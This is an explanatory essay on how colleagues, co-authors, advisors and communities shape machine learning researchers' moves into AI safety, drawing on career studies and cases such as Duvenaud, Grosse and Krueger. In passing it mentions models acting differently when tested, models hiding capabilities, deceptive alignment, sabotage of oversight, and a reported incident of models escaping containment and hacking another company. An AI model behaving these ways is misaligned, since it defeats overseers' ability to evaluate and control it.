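# Peers, mentors and communities in machine learning researchers' decisions to work on AI safety

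## What counts as a switch, and how other people can affect it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Most machine learning researchers work on something else, often capabilities research, whose main aim is to make AI systems more capable. Some of them later make safety their main subject, and many of these researchers already have a friend, a co-author or a former advisor in the field. The friend may have changed the researcher's mind, but the two may also have become friends because they worried about the same things, or both may have reacted to the same alarming news.

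### Which moves count

A switch is a machine learning researcher's move from other work to AI safety as their main research subject. A clear case is Irpan's move to the safety team at Google DeepMind after eight years in robotics, described in *switching to ai safety* (Irpan, 2024). He had first considered switching three years earlier.

Most public signs of concern fall short of a switch. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whose job is to make models more capable. Quitting is a stronger act than signing, but it may not be a switch either. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper,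 and he thought progress was already too fast (his statement is reprinted in thezvi, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). He left capabilities work, but whether he switched depends on what he did next. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains a move within the safety field, from Anthropic to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems.

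Research on scientists' careers often uses a much looser measure. In *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) counted scientists as having switched to a topic when they published their first paper on it. By that measure, a computer vision researcher who co-authors one paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules has switched, even if everything else she writes that year is about images. Findings based on this measure are useful, but they concern a smaller change, which a colleague can presumably bring about more easily.

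Students who enter safety as a first career are a separate case from researchers who switch fields. Many enter through a fellowship, a funded, months-long programme in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor. Students have no established line of research to abandon, so what persuades them may not be enough to persuade someone with ten years of publications in another area.

Whether someone has switched also depends on what counts as safety work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the terms that occur together in peer-reviewed safety papers. One of the clusters it found was on safe reinforcement learning, which means controlling an agent under constraints in an uncertain environment. Another included adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples designed to fool it. A person can work on either for years for the ordinary engineering reason that they want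 reliable products.

What counts as safety research also changes over time. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. A researcher who spent those years hardening language models against attack could have ended up near the centre of safety research without changing her subject. Depending on how someone classified her papers, she might look like a switcher. If her co-authors did the same work, the whole group would look as if they had followed one another into the field.

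### Four steps

To switch to AI safety, a researcher has to hear about the problem, take it seriously, decide to work on it and find a position. A different person can influence each step. Ines, a hypothetical researcher, has spent six years working on speech recognition at a large company.

At a conference dinner, a former fellow student tells Ines about an experiment in which a language model behaved better when it could tell it was being tested. She finds this odd and mostly forgets it. Some months later, the most senior scientist in her group brings up the same result in a meeting and treats it as a hard open problem. Ines had thought of such talk as science fiction, but now she spends a few weekends reading about it and comes to think that the danger is real. Her own work stays the same. Then a co-author suggests they spend three months testing whether a method they built for catching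 faults in speech models also works on language models that hide what they can do. It partly works, and Ines decides to make this her subject. Her old doctoral advisor tells her about an unadvertised opening on a safety team and writes to the head of the team on her behalf.

Each of these people has a tie to Ines, meaning a personal relation such as co-author, colleague, advisor, student or friend. The ties affected her in different ways. Her fellow student passed on information, and could also have passed on an argument. The senior scientist changed what seemed respectable. Her co-author offered a joint project, which let her try the work before committing her career to it. The advisor gave her access, which means the effect of ties on a person's chances of getting a post once that person already wants to switch.

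Concern about respectability can easily discourage people too. If the senior scientist had laughed, Ines might have done no reading at all. In *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people in the field had long kept quiet for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". Leahy campaigns on the issue, and he was describing what people would say in public, not what they would choose to work on. Still, a researcher who hears no colleague voice a worry may reasonably but wrongly infer that no colleague has one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. A long list of familiar names may make switching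 less embarrassing for the next person, though signing a letter does not itself count as a switch.

People get stuck between the steps. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an episode of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez told listeners that many of them already believed AI could go very badly very soon, but that quite a few would still spend the next year on the same work as five years ago. She was urging a general audience to move, and machine learning researchers are at most a minority of it. She also said that for years, when acquaintances asked her whether they should turn to AI safety, she answered "Yeah, maybe" because she was unsure how hard to push. She had now decided to stop hedging. Those acquaintances had heard of the problem and took it seriously, so they were at the third step, where a friend's answer might tip the decision.

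The fourth step stops people who have already decided to switch. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg reports spending some months applying for short research posts in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". A survey that counts only people who now hold safety posts leaves out everyone in his situation, so it will tend to overstate how well connected would-be switchers are.

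The order of the steps is not fixed. Ines could have accepted the joint project because it was a nice technical puzzle and started worrying only after she saw the results. She could also have gone through the first three steps alone, by reading a newspaper and a few papers.

Since all four things have to happen, their chances multiply. Suppose (the figures are made up) that a researcher has an 80% chance of hearing of the problem, a 40% chance of taking it seriously once she has heard, a 10% chance of then deciding to work on it and a 30% chance of obtaining a post if she tries. Her chance of switching is

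0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0096,

or about one in a hundred. A friend who makes certain that she hears of the problem raises this to 1.2%. A co-author whose project lifts the chance of deciding from 10% to 20% doubles it. By late 2026, with AI risk in the general news, few machine learning researchers can have failed to hear of the problem, so there is probably little left for ties to do at the first step and a good deal at the later ones.

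### Influence, reasoning and deference

Social influence is a change in a person's beliefs or choices caused by another person. When it passes from people who have switched to their contacts, researchers call it contagion, by analogy with disease. The term can mislead, because a contact may think an idea through before accepting it. Suppose Ines's fellow student had argued that, because training rewards a model for appearing to do what its developers want, a capable model might learn just to keep up that appearance. Ines looks for a weak premise, reads two papers that dispute the argument and ends up mostly convinced. The fellow student caused her to change her mind, but she also reasoned her way to the conclusion, and her reasons would still hold if she forgot who had given them to her. It is therefore a mistake to divide switchers into the influenced and the independent, since one person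 can be both.

A person defers when she adopts a view because people she trusts hold it, without having checked the reasons. One way to tell deference from being persuaded by an argument is to ask what would make her give up the view. If Ines checked the argument, learning of a flaw in it should change her mind. If she deferred, a flaw might not affect her, but hearing that the senior scientist had lost interest would unsettle her. Most people do some of each, checking the parts they are competent to check and trusting others for the rest.

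Deference can be sensible and still make it seem that more people have reached an opinion independently than really have. If ten people in a research group believe that AI is dangerous, but nine believe it because the tenth does, a newcomer impressed by their agreement is mistaking one person's judgement for ten.

There is little evidence on how much safety researchers defer to others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to that summary, they found close-knit networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. These conditions would encourage deference, but they don't establish that any particular researcher switched because of it. A newcomer can also use reputation only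 to decide whose arguments to read first.

### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

The people Ahmed and colleagues studied were mostly from circles with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Its members apply this to careers as well as donations, so what to work on is a normal topic of conversation among them. Some members prioritize risks from AI, often arguing that a catastrophe would prevent a very large number of future lives. Others work on global poverty or animal suffering.

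The rationalist community is the network of people around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members are interested in reasoning well, including by using probability and avoiding common biases, and they were discussing risks from AI when few machine learning researchers were. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism and has long had a hub in the San Francisco Bay Area, near several large AI companies.

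Surveys are the way to find out how many safety researchers came through either community. The two are awkward to study because several things happen in them at once. People join because they already care about certain questions, and members read the same essays, argue with each other, and hear over dinner who is hiring.

### Why connected researchers switch together

Suppose that Ines and her co-author both switch to safety within a few months of each other. One explanation is social influence, where one of them persuaded the other. Another is selection, also called homophily, where people who are already alike form ties. Perhaps the two began writing papers together because both cared about what their systems did in the world, and each would have ended up in safety even if they had never met. The third is a common cause, an event or setting that moves several connected people without any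 of them moving the others. For example, both may have read about the same accident.

Clustering among researchers is well documented. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Any of the three explanations would produce a figure like that, and so would access, if safety researchers mostly recruit people they know. Venturini and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to take up a topic when their co-authors were already working on it. They thought contagion was a natural explanation but conceded that they could not rule out selection.

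In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Irish Times reported that concern then rose at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that employees gathered to discuss what to do. If ten friends at those companies had switched in August, the incident could have been the common cause of all ten switches. But the friends would also have spent the month talking to each other about it, so even they would find it hard to separate the incident's effect from their influence on each other.

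Dates help somewhat, provided they are the dates of decisions. On 8 September Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. Benton's essay about leaving the same company appeared three days later, and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind's safety team posted about his own departure that weekend. Seen from outside, this looks like contagion. Yet Benton had left two weeks before he wrote, and Engels, as The Indian Express, in *‘We need more time’* (2026), reported, had left three weeks before his post, so both were gone before Coxon said anything. Benton wrote that he had planned to explain the decision in more detail at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more at once. A peer affected when he wrote the essay, then, and had no part in the decision that it explained. (Both men went from safety teams to METR, so neither move was a switch, but the same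 trap awaits anyone who dates switches by the posts that explain them.)

The effect of a tie depends on whether, and when, the person would have switched without it. Timing matters because many ties probably change only when someone switches. If Ines switched in 2026 but would otherwise have found the same argument herself and switched in 2028, her fellow student gained the field two years of her work. If she would never have switched without him, he gained it the rest of her career. If an interviewer asked whether a friend had influenced her, she would truthfully say yes in both cases.

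Credit for a switch also cannot be added up person by person. If Ines needed all four of her contacts, removing any one of them would have prevented the switch, so each of the four could claim full credit. If two friends would each have told her about the experiment, removing either one would have changed nothing, even though one of them did tell her. Nobody can observe the same researcher with and without her friends, so estimates of social influence have to compare different people. People with friends in AI safety tend to differ from those without them even before anyone tries to persuade them.

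## Colleagues and co-authors

Co-authorship is the easiest kind of tie to study because papers are dated and list their authors, so anyone can look up who wrote with whom and when each person first published on a new topic. The large studies of these records cover physics, biology, medicine and computer science in general. None measured switches to AI safety, so they can only suggest how much colleagues might matter there.

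### How a colleague can change a research direction

Colleagues talk about more than the project they share. If a researcher builds image classifiers with someone who also studies deceptive language models, she will hear about that research while they wait for an experiment to finish. She could read about it online, but her colleague knows her work and can point out which of her methods might be useful. He can also answer her first objection before she loses interest.

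*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) opens with the example of the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to make his career in statistics and econometrics. Then he got an office near Paul Samuelson's and the two became friends. Once they were talking regularly, Solow recalled, "it was impossible not to find my interests moving" towards mainstream economics.

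Researchers find it easier to try a new subject when they write their first paper on it with someone who has already published there. The co-author knows which questions specialists consider settled, which tests they trust and what a reviewer will object to. A newcomer working alone can take a year to learn this.

A colleague can also supply skills that the newcomer lacks. An expert on how neural networks learn may not know how to set up a test in which a model has a reason to deceive its overseers, while a safety researcher who builds such tests may not know how to trace the deception back to the training data. Together they can write a paper that neither could write alone, and each learns some of the other's skills.

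Finally, moving together is less risky than moving alone. Take Ines, the speech researcher, and the co-author who suggested a joint project to her. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that staying in speech recognition is worth 5 to her, whatever he does. Moving to safety alone is worth only 3, because she would lose her best collaborator and have nobody nearby to check her ideas. Moving with him is worth 7. If she thinks he will move with probability q, then moving is worth

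7q + 3(1 − q),

which is more than 5 only if q is above one half. If he reasons in the same way, the two could stay where they are for years, each waiting for the other, although both would prefer to be in safety together. One frank conversation could get both of them to move without either learning anything new about AI. Interviewers could easily miss this effect, since both researchers would truthfully say that they had believed the arguments all along. It also works in reverse: a valued co-author who has no intention of moving is a reason to stay.

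### Who takes up a co-author's topic

Venturini and colleagues looked for peer effects in OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications. They used papers from 1990 to 2022 with at most thirty authors, and relied on a classifier's labels to identify each paper's topic. They picked seven topics in physics, six in computer science and seven in biology and medicine. The computer science topics were compilers, mobile computing, cryptography, cluster analysis, image processing and parallel computing, all older and better defined than AI safety.

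For each topic, they chose a reference year and compared two periods of equal length. In the interaction window, just before the reference year, they recorded who wrote papers with whom. In the activation window, which starts with the reference year, they recorded who took up the topic. They repeated this for at least ten reference years per topic so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusual period.

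An author counted as active if she had published on the topic during the interaction window, and inactive if she had never published on it. Suppose the topic is cryptography and the reference year is 2010. Chen publishes a cryptography paper in 2007 and a database paper in 2008 with Okafor, who has never published on cryptography. Chen is active, and Okafor is inactive with one active contact. If his first cryptography paper comes out in 2012, he counts as having switched.

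Chen and Okafor's joint paper was not about cryptography, nor was any earlier collaboration that the researchers counted between an active and an inactive author. If Chen influenced Okafor, she did so outside the subject of their paper, perhaps in conversation. Venturini and colleagues therefore suggest that co-authors expose each other to topics outside their joint work.

Authors seldom took up a topic if they had no contacts active in it. They were much more likely to do so with one contact, and the probability kept rising with further contacts, though most of the increase came from the first few. Some of the difference between having no contacts and having one probably reflects how close people already were to the topic. For example, a computer scientist who has written with a cryptographer is likely to have more relevant training than one who hasn't, and so was already more likely to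 move into cryptography before the two met.

### Whether several contacts add up

If each contact has the same chance p of bringing about a switch, and the contacts act independently, a person with k contacts remains unmoved by all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. Her chance of switching is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.05, a person with one contact has a 5% chance of switching, a person with three has a 14.3% chance, and a person with five has a 22.6% chance. The last two figures are slightly below three and five times 5% because a person can switch only once, even if more than one contact would have persuaded them.

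Venturini and colleagues used this formula as a baseline. For each topic, they estimated p from people with exactly one contact, calculated how many people with more contacts would switch if the contacts were independent, and compared that with how many did. The numbers matched in cluster analysis, parallel computing and peptide sequences. Fewer people switched than predicted in fluid dynamics and statistical physics. The researchers suggest that these fields are so broad that a person's contacts may work in different parts of them and reinforce one another less. In most of the other fifteen topics, people with several contacts switched more often than the baseline predicted.

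The researchers counted a co-author once for every joint paper, so five contacts could be five people or one person with whom the author had written five papers. The extra switching could therefore be the effect of one close partnership, and it does not establish that people want to hear about a topic from several colleagues before they act. Counting the number of papers written with active co-authors gave similar results, but that method also counts five papers with the same person as five.

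Selection could also produce the excess. Suppose that 1,000 researchers have one contact each and that contacts have no influence. A hundred were already interested in the topic and have a 32% chance of taking it up, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. On average, 50 of the 1,000 will switch, or 5%. People with five contacts are more likely to have been interested already, since interested people seek out collaborators in the field. If 80 of every 100 people with five contacts were already interested, about 26 of the 100 will switch. That is more than the 22.6% the baseline predicts, even without any influence. This is why Venturini and colleagues could not rule out selection, and they conclude that their results may come from a mixture of selection and contagion.

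Safety research might resemble statistical physics more than cryptography in this respect. It ranges from making chatbots harder to misuse to developing abstract theories of agency, so a researcher with a friend working at each end may hear two rather different arguments for switching to the field.

### Prominent co-authors and crowded papers

Productive and highly cited co-authors seem to matter more than others. Venturini and colleagues ranked the active authors on each topic by productivity (the number of papers they had written on that topic) and by impact (how often, on average, other papers on the topic cited them). In all twenty topics, inactive authors who had written with someone in the most productive tenth were more likely to switch to that topic than those who had written with someone in the least productive tenth. The pattern was the same for impact, with a handful of exceptions.

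In a second analysis, the researchers calculated the share of each active author's co-authors who later took up the topic. They counted only co-authors who had worked with no other active author, so that each had only one possible source of influence among their co-authors. If Chen had two such co-authors and only Okafor took up the topic, Chen's share would be 50%. In every topic except gravitational waves, the most productive active authors were more likely than the least productive to have a share of at least 10%.

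"Prominence" may be a misleading name, because the researchers counted only papers on the topic being studied. A famous chemist with a single paper on dark matter would rank near the bottom for dark matter. The comparison is therefore partly between people who are committed to a topic and people who have worked on it only briefly. In AI safety, this would mean comparing a co-author who works on alignment full time with one who once helped with an alignment paper. The full-time researcher has more to say about the subject and more projects that a newcomer could join.

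The data on first papers fit that explanation. Among co-authors who switched, those who had worked with a prominent author were more likely to write their first paper on the new topic with that author. This pattern, which the researchers call chaperoning, suggests that a shared first project is a common way in, at least for people who know someone established. Some of these newcomers may have been the prominent author's students, who have less freedom than colleagues to choose a subject.

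The effect was weaker for authors who wrote with many people on each paper. Venturini and colleagues divided the most prominent authors into fifths by their number of co-authors per paper. Co-authors of the top fifth were less likely to switch than co-authors of the bottom fifth, except in chemotherapy and radiation therapy when the researchers measured prominence by impact. They call this dilution and think it happens because nobody can interact closely with a large number of collaborators. If so, appearing together on a long author list is poor evidence that two people have influenced each other. The study also left out papers with more than thirty authors, and many reports from the large AI companies have that many.

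### How often collaborators follow

Researchers who change subject often lose their collaborators. In *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least fifty papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They sorted each physicist's papers into topics by linking papers that cited the same earlier work. Of the people who had written at least two papers with a given physicist, on average 63% had worked with that physicist on only one topic, 25% on two and 12% on three or more.

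Two people with only a few joint papers have little opportunity to cover several topics, so the researchers checked what chance would produce. They swapped each joint paper for one that the same physicist had written with a different collaborator in the same year. In the shuffled data, 45% of collaborators shared only one topic with the physicist. Among collaborators with at least ten joint papers, 20% shared only one topic in the real data, compared with 6% in the shuffled data. Collaborations stick to one topic more than chance would explain, even when they produce many papers.

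When a physicist began a new topic, an existing collaborator had about an 11% chance of joining. The chance was 25% for collaborators who had published with the physicist in the previous two years. It was higher still for those with more joint papers, and for those whose joint papers had more citations.

These topics differ less than, say, robotics and AI safety do. A collaborator who won't follow a physicist from one kind of superconductor to another seems unlikely to follow a roboticist into alignment, though moral concern about AI could move people whom curiosity would not. The 11% also leaves out anyone who took up the new topic without writing about it with the physicist. A researcher who switches to safety might persuade a former co-author to switch too, but if the co-author joined a different team, this method would count that as a failure. With those reservations, Zeng and colleagues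 give some support to the idea that a researcher who switches loses most of her working partnerships, which makes even one collaborator willing to switch with her valuable.

They also found evidence of selection. The most highly cited physicists had more people among their frequent collaborators who worked with them on several topics. These physicists and their collaborators had also cited more of the same literature before they first worked together. Zeng and colleagues infer that highly cited scientists choose partners with similar interests, who then suit the next topic as well as the first. Two such people could change topics together without either influencing the other.

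Some joint moves will also be coincidences, probably more than in the past. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) found in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* that researchers now change topics more often than in earlier decades.

### Neighbours nobody chose

Co-authors choose each other, so their publication records can't fully separate influence from selection. A better test needs ties that people did not choose. Catalini found some on the Jussieu campus in Paris, where a public body began removing asbestos in 1997. Laboratories had to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say over where they went, and many ended up next to strangers.

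Catalini tracked 383 pairs of laboratories that came to share a building because of the moves and 248 pairs that the moves separated. He compared each pair with its own past, adjusting for campus-wide changes each year. This controls for anything permanent about a pair, such as working in related disciplines or having friends in the administration.

Laboratories that came to share a building were 3.5 times more likely to collaborate, though only 0.4% of all pairs collaborated in any given year. Collaboration did not rise before the moves, as it might have if laboratories had arranged to be near their intended partners, and it changed little in the first two years afterwards.

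Jussieu also shows how misleading ties can be when people choose them. Before the asbestos work, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than laboratories in different buildings. During the relocations this advantage shrank to 14%, too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the original advantage presumably arose because laboratories had settled near people they already wanted to work with. The 3.5-fold increase is compatible with this because it measures the change in collaboration among newly joined pairs, which had hardly worked together before.

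Most of the increase came from pairs whose papers had used different keywords before the move, though the estimate for these pairs is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Pairs in related fields gained little, which Catalini explains by saying they already knew of each other through conferences and journals. Machine learning researchers in different specialities mostly attend the same few conferences, so putting a safety team next to a computer vision team may do less to make the two groups aware of each other than the Jussieu figures suggest.

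Catalini also measured whether neighbours changed what they worked on, by comparing the literature that pairs of laboratories cited, excluding their joint papers. Laboratories cited more of the same work two or more years after they began sharing a building. Laboratories that the moves had separated gradually cited less of the same work, although they did not clearly collaborate less often. Solow's story seems to hold for laboratories as well as for friends, and the effect may need regular contact to last.

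However, a growing overlap doesn't show which laboratory moved towards the other. If a safety group and a capabilities group share a corridor for five years and come to read the same papers, the capabilities researchers may have become interested in safety, or the safety researchers may have drifted into capabilities. Anyone who hopes to spread concern about AI by mixing the two groups should expect the capabilities researchers to have some influence on the safety researchers too.

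Short meetings can start collaborations too. Catalini cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists to the same room for a 90-minute information-sharing session. Those who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Because the assignment was random, selection can't explain the difference. But applying for a grant together, or citing the same papers as the laboratory next door, is a much smaller change than giving up one's main subject. The Jussieu study and the grant experiment are good evidence that contact causes collaboration, and the Jussieu study offers some evidence that contact shifts research interests. Neither study measured how many individual scientists changed fields.

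### Duvenaud and Grosse

David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse are machine learning professors at the University of Toronto, and both now work on the risks of AI. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Duvenaud traced this to around 2017, when he and Grosse decided they were "finally going to actually try to contribute to AI safety", and both took on doctoral students.

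After the decision, Duvenaud moved into safety work gradually. He described himself in the following years as a mainstream academic with an interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), whom the safety community hoped to recruit partly for the legitimacy he would bring. The move led to a sabbatical at Anthropic, where he ran a team that tested whether models could sabotage human oversight. *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the MATS fellowship programme, dates the sabbatical to 2023 and 2024. He felt that he had a serious body of technical safety work to talk about only at the end of the sabbatical, some seven years after the decision.

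Grosse explains his own change differently. He told University of Toronto Magazine that he had followed discussions of AI risk for a long time and had "sort of bought into the arguments", but had thought the danger was far away until progress sped up. He said that as late as 2019 he would have denied that deep learning could reason. On his homepage, he also gives the speed of progress as his reason for working on alignment. In *Roger Grosse*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, he argues that humanity has never before built a technology that deliberately pursued long-term goals of its own, and that it has to prepare well in advance. He doesn't mention Duvenaud in any of these explanations.

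The two versions are compatible. Grosse was explaining why the problem matters, and a professor justifying his research to alumni or a non-profit is unlikely to add that a colleague was planning to work on it too. His silence about Duvenaud is therefore only weak evidence that Duvenaud made no difference to his decision. Duvenaud was introducing himself to listeners, and his phrase "we decided" leaves open who raised the idea and whether either needed persuading.

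The word "finally" suggests that Duvenaud and Grosse had both been meaning to do something about safety for a while. If so, they may have been in the same position as Ines and her co-author, each more willing to start once he knew the other would. Each would then have affected when the other started without changing the other's view of the danger. This would fit both accounts, but so would the simpler explanation that each would have taken on a safety student in 2017 anyway and they happened to discuss it.

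Grosse's later shift looks more like a response to events. If he still doubted in 2019 that deep learning could reason, the 2017 agreement can't have rested on a shared belief that the danger was close. Both men could see language models improve in the following years, and the same progress could have pushed both further into safety. Grosse also needed other people's skills less than most newcomers did, because his planned projects built on his group's knowledge of deep learning. He told the Future of Life Institute that he meant to focus on safety as much as he could while keeping up the quality of his research. He has since worked on influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples led a model to produce a particular output.

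Both professors went to work at Anthropic. Grosse joined its alignment team during his own sabbatical, according to the University of Toronto podcast series *What Now?*. One of them may have helped the other join, or Anthropic may have wanted both for the same reasons.

Such cases are also more likely to come to light when the colleagues follow through. Two professors who agreed in 2017 to work on safety but never did would have no reason to mention it in an interview. The story of Duvenaud and Grosse shows that colleagues can make this decision together, but not how often such agreements lead to safety work or what either man would have done alone.

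Duvenaud's later comments show peers influencing his work and public statements after he entered the field. When his sabbatical ended, he chose to study what happens to people once AGI exists. Explaining this choice to Filan, he cited a recent essay in which Andrew Critch argued that technical alignment was no longer especially neglected. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he credited his co-author Jan Kulveit with pushing for and developing one of the main arguments of their joint paper, *Gradual disempowerment*. He also said that he and his co-authors had agreed to make a habit of saying publicly that a coordinated delay in building superhuman systems would be good.

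Most of Duvenaud's department did not follow him. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the colleagues who took AGI seriously had left for AI companies, including Jimmy Ba, who co-founded xAI. Evidently, believing that powerful AI is near can lead people to build it as well as to guard against it. In Duvenaud's view, the machine learning researchers who stayed were the dismissive ones, an effect he called "evaporative cooling", after the way a liquid cools as its most energetic molecules escape. He added that he heard the same dismissals from philosophers, statisticians and economists, which partly undercuts his explanation, because their departments have presumably lost far fewer people to AI companies. But if he is even partly right, a young researcher who joins such a department will meet fewer colleagues who might encourage a switch to safety work, even though nobody there has changed their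 mind.

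## Advisors, students and mentors

A doctoral student depends on her advisor more than most researchers depend on any colleague. The advisor usually finds the money, decides which problems the group works on, reads drafts and writes recommendation letters for the student's next job. In a fellowship, a mentor does some of this for a few months. An advisor can allow a student to work on a topic or prevent her from doing so, a mentor can teach a newcomer how to do the work, and either can recommend her for a job. Students also influence their teachers. Yoshua Bengio and Scott Aaronson, two prominent computer scientists who took up safety in mid-career, had each taught a student who took it up years before they did.

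### Topics and attitudes

Few doctoral students can study whatever they like. The advisor's grants pay for certain projects, and she can judge work well only in fields she knows. A student in a medical imaging group who wants to study deceptive language models may meet no objection, but he will have to find his own problem, computing time and someone else to evaluate his results. Most students in that position will pick a topic in medical imaging. An advisor can therefore keep students out of safety research without having any opinion about it. She can also bring a student in by suggesting a safety project as his first, because it is easiest to continue with a subject after publishing several papers on it. Duvenaud and Grosse took on doctoral students when they decided to work on safety, and may have influenced several careers besides their own in this way.

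Students might also adopt their advisor's attitudes. The best evidence comes from biomedicine, where some scientists patent their discoveries. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, asked whether young scientists trained by advisors who patent later patent more themselves. Selection makes this hard to test, because a young biologist who already hopes to start a company may look for an advisor who has started one.

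Azoulay and colleagues argue that such choices are only partly deliberate. People choose each other for the few qualities that matter most to the relationship, and then encounter attitudes they had not considered. A biologist might choose a laboratory for its work on cell division and learn after arriving that its head patents everything he can. If patenting played no part in her choice and she later patents her own work, the similarity is more likely to come from his influence.

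Because patenting might still have played some part, the researchers used two statistical corrections. The first, inverse probability of treatment weighting, gives extra weight to people whose kind of advisor is unlikely given their background. In an invented example, 100 young scientists are keen on business and 100 are not. Of the keen ones, 80 join an advisor who patents, as do 20 of the others. Such an advisor raises anyone's chance of patenting later by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40% for the keen and from 10% to 20% for the rest. In a simple comparison, 36% of the scientists with a patenting advisor go on to patent, compared with 14% of those without one, a gap of 22 points that is more than twice the true effect.

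To correct it, the method weights each person by 1 divided by her chance of getting the kind of advisor she had. A keen scientist had an 80% chance of joining a patenting advisor, so each one who did counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. A scientist with no interest in business had a 20% chance, so each one who did counts as 1/0.2 = 5. Among those with patenting advisors, the 80 keen scientists now count as 100 people, and so do the 20 others. The same procedure evens out the scientists whose advisors don't patent. The comparison becomes 30% against 20%, and the difference of 10 points is the true effect.

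This works only if the researchers can measure whatever drove the choice. The second correction, an instrumental variable, is for cases where they can't. It uses something that affects which advisor a person gets but doesn't otherwise affect whether she patents. A lottery for laboratory places would be ideal, because only the advisor could then explain why the winners patented more. Instruments found in real careers are seldom so clean, and the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that they have no other effect. Azoulay and colleagues applied both methods, added qualitative evidence, and concluded that young scientists do adopt their advisors' orientation towards commercial science.

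Patenting is easier to take up than a new field, because a biologist who starts to patent can continue the same experiments. The argument that students choose their advisors only partly deliberately, and so are exposed to some of their influence by accident, also fit AI safety better in the past than it does now. In 2013 a student could join a machine learning group without wondering what its head thought about AI risk. A student who applies in 2026 can look up the professor's views and may well choose the group because of them. If that group's graduates then work on safety, there is no accidental exposure to study, and the students may already have wanted to work on safety when they joined.

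*Social Influence in Career Choice*, by Eesley and Wang, avoids the problem by studying an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to have entrepreneurial careers later, and the mentors also affected whether students joined early-stage companies. The effect was larger for students whose parents were not entrepreneurs. This makes sense if a mentor mostly shows that a career is possible, which the child of an entrepreneur already knows. By analogy, a mentor in AI safety might matter most to a researcher who has no other friends in the field. But these students had chosen to take a class on entrepreneurship, so most of them presumably had some interest in the career already. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a mentor can persuade someone who is already considering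 a career than that a mentor can lead someone to consider it in the first place.

### A student who argued with his advisor

David Krueger came to the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. One of his supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping develop the method. Krueger had entered the field largely because he was afraid that AI might cause human extinction. A fellow undergraduate had convinced him years earlier that creating AI would be the most important event in history, and his worry grew from his own reading and his low opinion of how societies handle new technology, not from an advisor. An online course by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, then persuaded him that human-level AI could be decades away, rather than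 the century he had assumed.

Krueger thought the experts in Montreal might have good reasons not to worry, be looking forward to the replacement of humanity, or not have really thought about it. He found that most of them had not really thought about it. He kept his opinions to himself at first, but when a lab-mate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, he said he thought it would eat the earth. He remembers everyone looking at him as if he were mad.

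The subject became harder to avoid after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger and posted the broadcast to the group's mailing list, along with an article critical of an open letter on AI risk. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Krueger kept arguing with other researchers for about a decade, and many of them mocked him for it.

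This is Krueger's own account, and he may overstate how alone he was, given that he turned out to have famous allies. But Bengio's recollections broadly support it. In autumn 2023, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that he guessed perhaps 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to the question (Lovely, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*). If that is roughly right, Krueger would most likely have been the only person in a laboratory of fifty who did.

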